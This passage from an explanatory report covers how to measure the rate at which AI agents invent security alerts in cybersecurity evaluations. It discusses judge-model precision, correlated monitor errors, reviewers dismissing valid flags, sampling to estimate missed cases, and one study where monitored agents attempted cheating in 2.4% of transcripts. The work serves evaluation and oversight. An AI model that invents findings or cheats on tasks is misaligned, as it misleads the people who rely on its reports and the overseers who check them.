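| Left after an independent check that keeps 1% of false flags | 12 | 14 | 46% |
| Left after a related check that keeps 50% of false flags | 12 | 705 | 1.7% |

A person spending 20 minutes on each log would need about 12 working weeks to read everything the judge flagged, and only about 1 in 107 of those logs would contain a true case. Reading the 26 logs that remain after the independent check would take about nine hours. The judge alone would reach 50% precision only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 run in 10,500.

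The second check helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose an agent correctly reports a theft, but the log is missing the tool output that showed it. The first judge will find no evidence of the theft and flag the report as invented. Any other judge that reads the same log will find the same gap, even if it is a different model from a different company, because the fault is in the log. Two copies of one model will also share other mistakes, such as a tendency to accept confident prose as true.

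A second check works better if it uses different evidence from the first. For instance, a program could look up 03:12 in the testers' own copy of the login record, where a gap in the log would not affect the result. But a second check that covers only flagged runs cannot recover an alert that the first judge missed. Running both judges on every run would help only if they tend to miss different alerts.

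Human reviewers' errors can also depend on the judge's. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false flags may be inclined to dismiss the next one even if it is correct. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags that monitors had raised on faulty training environments.

Testers could also filter the runs before the judge reads them. Suppose 5% of the runs contain a security alert of any kind, and the filter keeps only those runs and misses none. The judge would then read about 7,050 runs and, with the same error rates, return 13 true flags and 70 false ones, a precision of 16%. The actual precision would probably be lower, because the judge is most likely to make mistakes on runs that contain an alert, such as a true one or an honest misreading.

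### What would give a real rate

The number of confirmed cases is only a minimum, because it leaves out any that the search missed. To estimate how many were missed, people have to read a random sample of the runs that the judge did not flag, which number about 139,600 in the example. If they read 1,000 and find no invented alert, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence), or about 420 missed alerts. The laboratory could then say only that the total was between a dozen and more than 400. To bring the upper limit on missed alerts down to 14, people would have to read about 30,000 runs.

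Reading randomly chosen runs works much better when the behaviour is common. If 1 run in 100 contained an invented alert, a random sample of 1,000 runs would contain about ten. Testers could therefore start with the tasks where they expect the most invented alerts, such as those that require a finding and offer no way to report that there is none. They could then publish a rate for those tasks alone.

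Testers can estimate how many invented alerts a judge misses by using runs with known outcomes. They could mix 200 logs known to contain invented alerts into a larger set, without marking them, and count how many the judge flags. If it flags 190, it probably catches between 91% and 97% of similar alerts. The rate could be lower for alerts that agents produce, because those may be harder to spot than false alerts that testers write themselves. Alerts that agents invented in controlled tests, like the one with four harmless login lines, would be a better source. The set should also include true alerts and honest misreadings, so that testers can measure how often the judge wrongly flags the logs that are hardest to judge.

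A published rate also needs a denominator. In a study where Claude agents researched ways to fix ten alignment failures, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 monitor about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts at cheating in 39, or 2.4%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.8% and 3.3%, if the monitor made no mistakes. By contrast, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised details later. The announcement didn't give the number of runs scanned, so on its own it can't support an upper limit on the rate, which would be much higher after finding nothing in 300 runs than in 300,000.

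The monitor's mistakes add uncertainty that the sampling range doesn't include. In its September assessment, Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates from a single classifier than about comparisons between conditions. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of runs would produce a rate of about 1% for a behaviour that never occurs. But if it flags 1% of runs under one set of instructions and 9% under another, the difference probably isn't due to the monitor's mistakes, unless the second set also makes harmless logs look more suspicious.

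Repeated runs of one task are not independent. Four of the six runs that Anthropic found in July came from the same exercise and affected the same company. A laboratory that finds ten invented alerts should therefore report how many tasks they came from, because ten alerts from one badly built task would be little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. It should also describe the runs it searched. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were cybersecurity evaluations, so even a perfect count of their invented alerts would not give the rate for an agent that runs a shop.
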